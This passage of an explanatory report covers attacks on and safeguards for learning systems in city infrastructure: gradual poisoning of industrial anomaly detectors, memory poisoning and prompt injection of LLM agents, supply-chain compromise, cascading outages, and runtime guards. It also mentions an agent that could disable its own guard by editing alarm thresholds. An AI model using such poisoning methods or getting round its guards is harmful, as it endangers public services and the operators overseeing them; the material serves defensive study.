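The detector can prevent this by also measuring from a fixed reference. In the last column, the baseline must stay within 3 units of the original 50.

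| False readings so far | Baseline without a cap | Highest reading accepted | Highest reading accepted with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 55 | 55 |
| 100 | 55 | 60 | 58 |
| 200 | 60 | 65 | 58 |
| 400 | 70 | 75 | 58 |

With the cap, the attacker gains 3 units in the first 60 readings and nothing more, however long the attack continues. Slower learning alone would only delay the attacker. If the baseline moved by 0.1% instead of 1%, the attacker would need 4,000 readings, which take less than three days.

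Because of the cap, if the utility decides to keep the tank at 60, the detector will raise false alarms until someone changes the reference. That person should check the level without relying on the gauge, since a new reference taken from it could treat the attacker's false readings as normal.

Genuine readings also limit how far false ones can move the baseline. If every second reading came from an accurate gauge at 50, the baseline would stop rising about 5 units above that, where each genuine reading lowers it as much as each false one raises it.

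### Poisoning experiments on industrial detectors

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) tests this weakness on neural networks. The detector learns to reproduce normal readings and raises an alarm when it reproduces new ones badly. Operators retrain such detectors because of natural drift, which made an old detector useless in one case the paper cites.

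The attacker in the study controls one sensor and knows everything about the detector, including its weights and when it retrains. The sensor's false readings reach both the detector and the plant's controller. Only readings that raise no alarm enter the new training data, so the attacker has to change them gradually, as with the tank.

The team took seven attacks on tank levels from recordings of SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore, and recreated them on the plant's normal data. They tried each attack on detectors that examined sequences of 2, 10, 20 or 30 readings, for a total of 28 cases. A simple method that moves step by step from normal readings towards the false ones got the detector to accept the attack in 25 cases. A more elaborate method, which calculates how each false sample would change the retrained model, succeeded in 20. The successful attacks needed 1 to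 39 false samples, each a long stretch of readings.

Three defences helped:

- A lower alarm threshold made many of the retested attacks fail. The threshold could drop to a quarter of its usual value without causing false alarms on the plant's data.
- Longer sequences usually forced the attacker to supply more false samples. They cost little accuracy: the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, fell from 0.846 with single readings to 0.824 with sequences of 40.
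- Two detectors with different sequence lengths were harder to poison together. On artificial signals, one attack needed 62 false samples against the pair, compared with eight and five against each detector alone.

The network's design also crudely limited the attack, because its last layer couldn't produce values outside a set range. Even an attacker with unlimited time couldn't teach it to accept arbitrary readings.

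*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), an earlier study from the same group, concluded that such detectors resist poisoning better than models that recognise images or malware. The later paper's results partly support this, because many of its attacks required more false data than the original training set contained, and ordinary changes in the plant or an alert operator could interrupt them. Its high success counts show what a fully informed attacker could do to recorded data, but they are weaker evidence about a working plant because the attacks were not tested on one.

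An attacker could craft readings that a frozen detector mistakes for normal ones, without interfering with its training. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) applies this approach to SWaT data. Kravchik and colleagues point out that causing serious physical damage this way can be very hard when the attacker controls only some of the sensors, which is one reason an attacker might choose the slower method of manipulating training.

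Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested 11 kinds of detector that learn from stored records. They contaminated the SWaT training data with false or altered records equal to 1% to 10% of the clean data. An attacker would need to know roughly how the detectors work but wouldn't need their weights. Recordings of attacks passed off as normal operation did the most harm, especially to detectors that compare a reading with its nearest neighbours, probably because one planted recording gives every similar attack a close neighbour. Random noise in normal records did comparatively little harm, though the study tested only one strength of noise.

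Some simpler statistical detectors stayed relatively stable, and the neural networks fell in between. A detector's accuracy on clean data did not predict how well it withstood contamination, so a utility that chose the most accurate detector in a trial on clean data could have chosen one of the easiest to poison. Real detectors may do worse than these results suggest, because Ozbek and colleagues set every alarm threshold on uncontaminated data, which a utility with corrupted records might not have.

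### False memories and altered manuals

An attacker may be able to mislead an agent just by changing something it reads. Suppose the maintenance agent looks up a pump on a web page and saves a summary. If someone has altered the page to include a false instruction, the agent may save that too. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) examines this kind of attack, in which false data enters an agent's memory through its tools during regular work.

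*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides memory poisoning into three stages: the agent must store the false information, retrieve it for a later task and act on it. If the agent stores 80% of false instructions, retrieves half of those when they matter and acts on 60% of those it retrieves, a single attempt succeeds 24% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6). Halving any one of these rates halves the chance of success, so the operator can work on whichever stage is easiest to control. But at the original 24% rate, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once.

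*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences. Planted memories shifted their responses towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. The agents also completed 91% to 97% of ordinary tasks correctly, so an acceptance test of normal work wouldn't have revealed the problem. A defence that sanitises the memory reduced the overall rate to 27%, but the rate ranged from 8% at the lowest of three difficulty levels to 37% at the highest. False entries succeeded more often when they came through tools or other agents than when users typed them in, which suggests that a city can't rely on vetting its staff's requests.

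Laboratory success rates may exaggerate the danger. One well-known attack reportedly planted false memories more than 95% of the time, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that it was tested under largely idealised conditions.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that letting agents save and retrieve information freely helps them with long tasks but also gives attackers more ways to attack them. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, and existing defences against it only partly protect an agent's memory.

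Restarting an ordinary agent clears an injected instruction. Lin and colleagues point out that an instruction saved by a self-evolving agent survives the restart, so the attacker no longer needs access. They also found that the security scanner in the Hermes framework blocked at most one of their 40 malicious payloads. As with the faulty gauge, cleaning the agent's memory isn't enough if the altered manual is still on the server.

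### Suppliers and updates

A city that protects its own sensors and records can still install a compromised model. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, defines the AI supply chain as everything needed to build, deploy and operate a system. That includes training data, weights, software libraries, reference documents, cloud services and the channel that delivers updates.

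In the review's main hypothetical example, a grid operator uses a supplier's AI assistant to help diagnose faults. An attacker compromises a model update or a document source, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. A tired operator under time pressure accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. The review reports no experiment measuring how often such an attack would work, so there is less evidence for this attack than for false readings or poisoning.

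Supplier updates are still worth guarding because a single update may reach every junction in a city, and other cities as well, whereas one car can distort the queue at only one junction.

The usual checks help only partly. A digital signature proves that an update came from the supplier and hasn't been changed since, but it will still be valid if an attacker altered the training data before the supplier signed the model. Acceptance tests may miss a fault that appears only under a rare condition. For the junction with 8 × 10¹⁷ possible sets of counts, a million random tests would have about one chance in 800 billion of hitting a trigger that consists of a single set. A real trigger would probably cover more sets, but the testers wouldn't know which sets to test.

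Thapa and colleagues recommend tracking where data and models come from, keeping a list of an AI system's components, and controlling updates. When someone discovers that a library or dataset is compromised, a city can use the list to find out within minutes which of its systems contain it, although the list doesn't show whether a component is safe.

### Telling an attack from ordinary drift

The detector's baseline might rise because of an attacker, a worn gauge or a new pumping schedule, and its record of accepted readings could look the same in all three cases. The contamination that Ozbek and colleagues studied can also happen by accident, for instance when someone records the wrong dates for an old attack and readings taken during it go into the archive as normal operation.

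A wrong diagnosis matters because retraining on recent data, the usual remedy for drift, completes the attack if someone has altered that data.

Attacks are rare, which makes the diagnosis harder. Suppose a utility sees 50 ordinary shifts a year and one attack every ten years. Its test flags 90% of attacks and 5% of ordinary shifts. In an average year the test flags 2.5 ordinary shifts and 0.09 attacks, so only about one flag in 29 is a real attack. Staff investigating these flags will nearly always find a harmless cause, and after a few years they may stop looking carefully.

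Physical checks can narrow the possibilities. If 100 cubic metres an hour flow into a tank and 80 flow out, its contents must grow by 20 cubic metres an hour. If a gauge shows the level falling, the gauge or a flow meter is wrong, or the tank is leaking. The check doesn't reveal whether a person or a fault is responsible, but it rules out a harmless change of routine. The utility can then stop the detector from learning while it investigates.

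A defence that relies on flow meters only works if the attacker doesn't also control them. Kravchik and colleagues warn that spare sensors protect against faults better than against attackers, because related sensors often share a location, a level of protection and a supplier. Comparing readings with an engineer's handheld gauge is slow, but the result is harder to falsify remotely.

### Are conventional break-ins easier?

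One objection is that an attacker who could guess a password would not spend weeks poisoning a detector. An intruder who can send commands to a pump does not need to manipulate the software that guides its operation. In the attack Kravchik and colleagues describe, the attacker must already have taken over a sensor, which is itself a conventional compromise.

Dragos's reporting on real intrusions supports this, finding that intruders who use AI still rely on familiar weaknesses such as poor passwords and exposed links between office and control networks. WaterISAC's notice to water utilities, *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, likewise warns that AI is making common weaknesses easier and faster to exploit. By contrast, the traffic and water-plant attacks described above used simulators or recorded data. For a small utility with default passwords on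 its control systems, changing those passwords should be a much higher priority than research into poisoned data.

The objection is weaker where an attacker doesn't need to break in. A driver whose car holds several valid certificates could make a queue look longer than it is without entering the city's network, and someone who edits a public web page might influence an agent that reads it. These attackers may also want something a break-in wouldn't easily give them, such as a shorter journey every morning without anyone noticing.

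Conventional break-ins can also lead to poisoning. An intruder who spends a month in a utility's archive of past readings could alter the data that will be used to retrain its detector. Staff might find the intruder, change every password and rebuild the servers, yet still train the new detector on the altered archive. To avoid this, they need to know when the break-in began and have a copy of the readings from before then that the intruder couldn't reach.

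## How does a failure in one city service spread to others?

When one city service fails, others may fail too, for three main reasons. They may depend on it, as traffic signals depend on electricity. They may run the same software and share its fault. Many separate systems may also react to the same event at once and overload something they all use. Learning systems add most to the risks from shared software and simultaneous reactions, because one supplier can install the same model in many places.

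### Physical dependence

A pump stops when it loses electricity, however good its software is. Sharma and Pursiainen describe electricity and communications as common "escalation hubs", where a small failure can grow because many other services depend on them.

Two services can also depend on each other. A power company uses phone masts to coordinate its repair crews, and the masts need power. Suppose the masts have batteries that last four hours, and a repair takes three hours with working phones but twice as long without them. If the crew starts at once, it finishes before the batteries run out. If blocked roads delay it by two hours, the phones fail with an hour's work left, which then takes two hours. The two-hour delay therefore lengthens the power cut by three hours, from three to six.

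A learning system can add dependencies. An old traffic signal timer needs only electricity, but a controller that gets its decisions from a supplier's server also needs that server and a data connection.

### Shared software and models

Suppose ten water utilities each have a 1% chance per year that their demand model fails badly. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten happen in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. If all ten utilities use the same model, and it has a 1% chance per year of a fault that affects every copy, the chance that they all fail in the same year is 1%. Engineers call multiple failures from one shared fault a common-cause failure.

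The last column of the table shows an intermediate case, in which a tenth of each utility's risk comes from a shared component and the rest is specific to that utility.

| | Independent models | One shared model | A tenth of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 9.6% | 1% | 8.7% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

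When utilities share a model, the average number of failures doesn't rise and years with any failure become rarer, but the utilities are more likely to fail together. A utility that fails can usually borrow staff or water from its neighbours, but not if they have failed too. Even a small shared component removes most of the protection that utilities get from failing independently.

Buying from different suppliers gives limited protection against a common failure, because two suppliers may have trained their models on the same data. Online learning could make copies of the same model less alike, since each would learn from its own city. That would reduce the risk of a common failure, but every copy would then need its own checks. Agents that exchange skills would become more alike, and an error learned by one could spread to all of them.

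In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to its customers' Windows computers over the cloud. The Hacker News (2024) reported that the update crippled millions of devices. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the program that checked the rules expected 21 inputs, but the program that applied them received only 20. The mismatch could stay hidden as long as every rule accepted any value in the 21st field, because the software didn't need to read that field. When a new rule required a specific value there, a case CrowdStrike had no test for, the software read past the end of its data and the computers crashed.

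In the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage, organisations with no physical connection to each other failed together because they had bought the same product. No attacker caused the outage, and CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) states that an attacker couldn't have exploited the bug. Recovery took days. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of the Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

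CrowdStrike's own staff changed the software and released the update, so the CrowdStrike incident is not evidence about self-evolution. The fault was a mismatch between two ordinary programs, so it isn't direct evidence about learned models either. A fault in a shared model could be harder to notice than a crash, because a model whose water forecasts were 10% too low would keep running, and utilities that compared their forecasts would find that they agreed.

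### Many systems reacting to the same cue

Systems can also fail together when every one of them works correctly. Suppose a city has 20,000 electric-car chargers of 7 kW each, and all of them start when the electricity price drops at midnight. Demand jumps by

20,000 × 7 kW = 140,000 kW = 140 MW.

If each car needs two hours of charging and the start times are spread evenly over eight hours, only a quarter of the cars charge at once. The peak is then 35 MW, although the cars use the same 280 MWh of energy.

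Local transformers may overload before the wider grid does. Engineers size them on the assumption that households won't all use their full supply at once. A 400 kW transformer that serves 80 of these chargers would have a load of 560 kW at midnight from the chargers alone.

A random delay in each charger would flatten the peak, but some drivers' cars would finish charging later. Raising the midnight price might not help for long if the chargers learn from prices, because they could all move to the next cheapest hour. This resembles the route-advice service whose forecasts sent drivers back and forth between two roads. The problem comes from many chargers acting at once, so testing one charger by itself wouldn't reveal it.

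### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

All three routes may have played a part on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation run by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Exponent's *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event* (2026), an engineering investigation that PG&E commissioned, puts the start at about 1:04 p.m. The most likely direct cause was the failure of an insulating board in the switchgear, and moisture and dirt probably contributed. A heater meant to keep the equipment dry was probably off, because it was wired to run only when two circuit breakers were both open, and one was closed. At the peak, more than 120,000 customers were without power, or about 130,000 according to PG&E (2026).

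Many traffic signals went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes these requests as a precaution from the company's early deployment that had worked in smaller power cuts. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

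Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that it had few problems in the first hours of the outage. At about 5 p.m., its cars' requests for confirmation began to far exceed the usual number, and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions where the traffic lights were out, which added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) described cars that stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

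A delay that matters little when one car needs remote help can block streets when hundreds need it at once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point that day. If all 829 had needed help at once and each reply took 30 seconds, the 70 operators would have needed about six minutes to answer them all, even with no requests from other cities. The 30 seconds is an assumption, but a queue would form at any realistic speed.

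Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area between noon and 11 p.m. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. KQED and the county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) both reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That can't be right if only 829 were in the area, so they seem to have mistaken stops for vehicles.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed jointly with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and one public-transport vehicle lost 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold, on a day when emergency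 calls were about 40% above average.

Firefighters on their way to the burning substation also had to move a Waymo. That car may have stopped for a reason other than the power cut, because the first crew arrived at 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests. It is therefore uncertain whether the failure spread from power to traffic and back to power. SFMTA concedes that it can be difficult to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut.

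Some other links are also uncertain. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which would have made it harder for cars to reach their remote operators. In its filing, Waymo blames the number of requests and doesn't mention lost connections, but it does mention power cuts at its own facilities, which led it to start recalling cars at about 3 p.m.

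The jam was also harder to clear than separate breakdowns would have been. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which they moved mattered. A system that treats each car as independent may struggle to work out that order.

The case is good evidence that a failure can spread from electricity to signals, from signals to taxis and from taxis to ambulances, even though ambulances aren't connected to the power grid. It isn't evidence about self-evolving AI because, by Waymo's account, the cars followed a procedure designed by its engineers, which the company later changed through updates to the whole fleet. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests, and an alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. These updates should make the same jam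 less likely, but any mistake in them would also reach every car.

### A scenario: the grid assistant's advice

San Francisco's chain of failures began with damaged equipment. In the earlier example of the grid operator's AI assistant, the chain begins with false information. It is a scenario, not an event. The paper by Thapa and colleagues, who work at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, uses it to explain five dimensions of risk:

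1. An attacker uses AI to prepare a convincing false instruction. The paper calls this dimension capability emergence, meaning the new abilities that AI gives to attackers and defenders.
2. The instruction gets into a model update, or into the manuals, fault tickets and grid notes that the assistant consults. These are infiltration pathways, the routes by which tampering reaches a system before anyone uses it.
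3. The operator accepts the assistant's unsafe switching advice. Here the dimension is control authority, or who actually determines the outcome. The operator could have refused, but had neither the time nor the information to judge the advice.
4. The action puts more load on neighbouring parts of the grid. Other tools then reuse the same false information, which makes the problem harder to contain. This is cross-system propagation.
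5. Diagnosis is slow, nobody is sure whether the operator or the supplier is responsible, and the staff have little experience of incidents involving AI. The paper calls the ability to detect, contain and recover from a failure response capacity.

The attacker is involved only at the start. An engineer who left an outdated manual in the assistant's library could cause the same bad recommendation and everything that follows it.

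The evidence is weakest on how failures spread from one system to another. Thapa and colleagues found only 23 sources on this, compared with 157 relevant to capability emergence, and they acknowledge that failures spreading between sectors through AI are hard to observe. These counts measure how much has been published on each topic, not how often either occurs.

AI might speed up cascading failures that used to take hours, leaving operators too little time to step in. This is plausible for water, where a tank takes hours to empty. It would be less of a change for electricity, because the relays that disconnect overloaded lines already act faster than a person could.

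### Does connecting networks make them more fragile?

Two well-known modelling studies appear to give opposite answers. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) studied pairs of networks, such as power stations and communications servers, in which every node depends on a partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it remains connected to the main cluster of its own network. When some power stations fail, their servers fail too. That cuts off other servers, whose power stations then fail, and so on.

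For random networks there is a formula for where this ends. Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, k the average number of links per node, and S the share of nodes still working at the end. Then

single network: S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

coupled networks: S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the surviving cluster. A coupled node and its partner both need such a link, so the expression is squared. With four links per node, the results are:

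| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually as more of its nodes fail at the start, and reaches zero only at 75%. The coupled pair collapses completely as initial failures rise from 38% to 39%. An operator who judged the danger from earlier, smaller failures would badly underestimate it.

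Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) reached a different conclusion in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*. Using more detailed models of a power grid coupled to a communications network, they found that more coupling made the system less vulnerable in all but the most extreme case.

When a power line fails, its load moves to other lines according to the laws of physics and may overload one far away. A grid can therefore lose power while it is still connected, which a model based only on connections can't represent.

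Communications can limit a power failure. Suppose two lines, each able to carry 100 MW, supply a district that uses 160 MW, and one line fails. The other line overloads and disconnects, and the district loses all 160 MW, unless the control room can communicate with the grid. It can then disconnect 60 MW of demand in time and keep the other 100 MW supplied.

Even unreliable communications help, as long as losing them does no damage. But they can do more harm than good if a communications failure itself cuts the power. Suppose a power line fails once in ten years and the control room saves 100 MW of supply each time, or 10 MW a year on average. A blackout of the whole district loses 160 MW. If communications failures alone caused one more often than once every 16 years, the average loss would exceed the 10 MW a year saved (160 ÷ 16 = 10), and the district would be better off without the connection.

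The two studies disagree mainly about what happens when one system loses another that it depends on. Buldyrev and colleagues assume it stops at once, while Korkali and colleagues assume it may only lose some control. The more detailed models seem to represent a modern grid better, but an electric pump without a backup supply does stop at once when the power fails. Neither study covers the common-cause failures described above, in which a shared fault disables unconnected systems.

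A city can partly choose whether a failure spreads. A signal controller that returns to a fixed timing plan when it loses its server keeps traffic moving, while one that shuts off disrupts traffic too. Waymo's cars had a partial fallback. When signals were out, they could still follow the four-way-stop rule, but a car that had requested confirmation stayed where it was until somebody answered.

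## Can a learning system be held to safe actions while it runs?

A fallback is useful only if something switches to it in time. A runtime guard does this for a learning system by checking each action before the equipment carries it out.

### A trusted controller behind an untrusted one

Many guards follow the Simplex architecture of Sha and colleagues. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test complex new controllers safely on critical equipment and update control software during operation. It has three parts:

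- A high-performance controller, which usually works better than the alternative but has no guarantee of safety. In a city, this would be the learning system.
- A safe controller, which is simpler and which engineers have verified. This is the fallback.
- A monitor, which decides which of the two controls the equipment.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the aviation example of Auto GCAS, which takes over if an aircraft is about to hit the ground and performs a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. The untrusted controller in such a design can even be a human pilot.

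*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the design of the monitor's switching rule the key challenge. The monitor has to switch away from the learning system early enough to prevent harm, but not so early that the system is wasted. One approach, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes, is to use the computing time available before the next decision to calculate where the equipment could end up.

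The system also needs a rule for returning control from the fallback to the neural network. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that in the traditional design, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. The paper's version can return control to the neural network and retrain it after a mistake. A utility might still prefer the older rule at first, because a permanent handover forces somebody to find out what went wrong.

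The fallback itself may be too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that verification. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

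### A tank with an 8-metre limit

Suppose a water tank must never fill above 8 m, and a learned controller proposes every ten minutes how much to pump. A guard for this tank could work in four steps:

1. Engineers define the safe states, here every level up to 8 m.
2. The guard predicts the highest level that the proposed action could cause, by adding the expected rise and the gauge's largest possible error to the current reading.
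3. If that level is above 8 m, the guard replaces the action with a safe one.
4. The guard returns control to the learned controller once a fixed condition holds.

At a reading of 7.6 m, the controller proposes an action that would raise the level by 0.3 m. The gauge can be wrong by 0.2 m, so the tank could reach

7.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 8.1 m,

and the guard refuses. If the gauge is accurate, the level would only have reached 7.9 m, but the guard has to allow for the worst case.

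| Gauge reading | Proposed rise | Highest possible level | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 m | 0.3 m | 7.8 m | Allow |
| 7.5 m | 0.3 m | 8.0 m | Allow |
| 7.6 m | 0.3 m | 8.1 m | Refuse |
| 7.6 m | 0.2 m | 8.0 m | Allow |

The guard could replace the refused action with a smaller rise of 0.2 m, or hand control of the tank to a fallback that closes the inlet. The smaller rise keeps more of the controller's plan, but the fallback is better if repeated refusals suggest that something is wrong with the controller. If the guard returned control as soon as the reading fell to 7.5 m, the controller could propose another 0.3 m at once, and the pump might switch on and off all day. Waiting until the reading fell to 7 m would reduce the switching.

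An engineer can check this calculation by hand, but every number in it has to be right. If the utility installs a stronger pump that raises the level by 0.4 m instead of 0.3 m, the guard will still allow the action at 7.5 m, and the tank could reach 8.1 m. The guard also needs a lower limit to keep the tank from running dry.

### Shields for reinforcement learning

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a guard called a shield. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the action the learner chooses and replace it if it is unsafe. The second method also works with a controller that has finished training.

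One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. A program builds a shield by treating the tank as a game with 602 states, in which one player sets the valve and the other chooses any flow within those ranges. The shield forbids every valve setting that would let the second player force the tank to overflow or run dry.

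The finished shield keeps the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, and inflow can add up to 2 litres each second, so opening it at 95 litres could bring the tank to 101. A guard that checked only one second ahead would still let the valve open at 95 litres, because the tank would hold at most 97 litres a second later.

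A shield doesn't depend on how the learner works. In the earlier notation, the learner proposes f(x; w) and the equipment receives g(x, f(x; w)), where g is the shield. If g returns a safe action for every possible proposal, changing the weights w can't make the result unsafe. This is a major advantage with a self-evolving system, because test results apply only to the version tested.

The advantage disappears if the learning system can change the guard. An agent with permission to edit alarm thresholds could disable its own protection, so the guard should run on separate equipment that the agent can't alter. Such a guard could have prevented the broken pump in the earlier example by blocking a restart unless a float switch showed water in the supply tank. The block would apply whether the agent had learned the bad shortcut by accident or an attacker had planted it. The float switch has to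 be separate from the pressure gauge because the gauge is often wrong, which is why the agent overrides the alarm.

Alshiekh and colleagues say a shield has to stay on after training, though operators may want to remove it after a long quiet period. If the learner receives the reward for the safe action that replaced its own, it never learns to avoid the unsafe one. Punishing unsafe choices helps but doesn't guarantee that they disappear from the final policy. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) reports the same limitation for penalties in heating and ventilation control.

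Shields need a model of the equipment, a known set of safe states or an outside supervisor, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) warns that a badly designed shield can make the learner too cautious. The guarantee holds only while the model is right. If 3 litres a second flowed into the hot-water tank, for example, the 93-litre rule would no longer prevent an overflow.

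### Experiments with and without a guard

Recent experiments have tested safety guards for water, heating, power and traffic systems, all on simulated equipment. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses demand records from university buildings to simulate rooftop water tanks. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) covers one bedroom in a Swiss research building that has to limit its energy use when the grid operator asks. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) includes a test in which a line is disconnected in a small model grid. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) applies its guard to vehicles rather than traffic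 signals.

| Simulation | Measure | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tanks, usual demand | Worst risk score | 6.17 | 2.76 |
| | Average energy cost | $6,169 | $6,872 |
| Water tanks, more erratic demand | Worst risk score | 11.00 | 4.36 |
| | Average energy cost | $6,516 | $6,901 |
| Bedroom heating, one month | Grid operator's requests | Some missed | All met |
| | Cost | 18.07 francs | 19.42 francs |
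| | Discomfort (degrees × hours) | 100.6 | 103.6 |
| Small power grid, line outage | Steps survived, out of 200 | 50 | 158 |
| | Peak line loading (limit = 1) | 1.21 | 1.14 |
| Vehicles on four road layouts | Average collisions with the road edge | 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 | 0 on all four |

The water guard made the worst cases much less risky, but it kept only about 40% of the money that the unguarded system saved. The risk score rises as the tank moves away from half full and as the pumps draw more power. A conventional controller scored 2.04 and spent $7,344, and the guard kept the learned controller's accumulated risk within 1.4 times the conventional controller's. Averaging the learned and conventional actions worked less well. An equal mix had a worst score of 4.56, and Yang and colleagues prove that no fixed mix can guarantee the limit unless it gives the learned controller no weight.

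Another conventional controller, which had an accurate forecast of the next hour's demand, scored 1.14 and spent $7,347. So a utility that cared mainly about risk might gain more from a better conventional controller than from guarding a learned one. The guard also sets its limit relative to the conventional controller rather than at a fixed water level. If that controller handles a day badly, the guard still allows the learned one to do somewhat worse.

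In the heating experiment, the guard divides the remaining energy budget by the remaining time and limits how far the controller can depart from that average. The guarded controller met every request from the grid operator but raised cost by 7% and discomfort by 3%. In their summary, Jüni and colleagues describe it as better on energy and cost than the learned controller alone. The month's figures support this only for cost, and only against a version that ignores the grid operator's requests. The guard enforces an energy budget, so the room can still get too cold.

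The power result is the least reassuring. Even with the guard, average peak loading was 14% above the limit, although Malik describes safety as a hard rule that holds regardless of the learned controller. The guard checks one step ahead and, according to the appendix, replaces a refused action with no action, which probably can't relieve a line that the outage has already overloaded. A redesigned controller with the same kind of guard survived all 200 steps with a peak loading of 0.85, but the guard intervened on average only once every four runs, so most of the improvement must have come from the controller. On a larger grid, every version survived to the end, including the unguarded one. The study deserves limited weight because it is a preprint that still contains an instruction to replace two of its figures.

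Preventing every collision is impressive, but the vehicle controller was undertrained, so these figures overstate what a guard would add to a good one.

### When stopping is not safe

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows why guards for vehicles can work well in tests. Its strictest guard allows an action only if the simulated car could still reach a known safe state afterwards, such as a complete stop. This guard allowed no violations. A learned guard, which estimates from experience whether a state is safe, reduced violations but offered no formal guarantee.

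City services often can't be made safe by switching them off. A street may flood if a storm pump stops, and a power grid has to keep supply and demand balanced. Even a stationary car can do harm, as when a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance in San Francisco. Engineers therefore have to choose a fallback that keeps an adequate service running, such as a fixed timing plan for traffic signals or a float switch that turns a pump on and off.

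In some recent designs, the guard is also a learning system. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) uses a learned classifier to choose between the main controller's actions and a fallback controller's. This may be practical where the physics is complicated, but the classifier can make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs for the same reasons the main controller can.

### The proposal for urban safety envelopes

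*Ensuring Safe Physical AI in Urban Mobility via Hazard-Informed Synthesized Envelopes* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, August 2026) proposes guards for robots in city streets. It defines an urban safety envelope as the range of conditions in which a robot or vehicle can interact safely with its surroundings. The envelope combines traffic rules, distances and the physical limits of the machine. A delivery robot approaching a crossing, for example, has to give way to pedestrians, plan a path that stops in time, and brake within the limits of its motor.

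Engineers would start from a list of known hazards and generate simulated scenes that range from safe to nearly dangerous. A model would learn from these scenes to estimate how close a robot is to the limits of safe operation. While the robot runs, separate software would correct or reject commands outside those limits. If the estimated margin became too small, the software would pass control to a verified fallback, which might slow the robot or brake.

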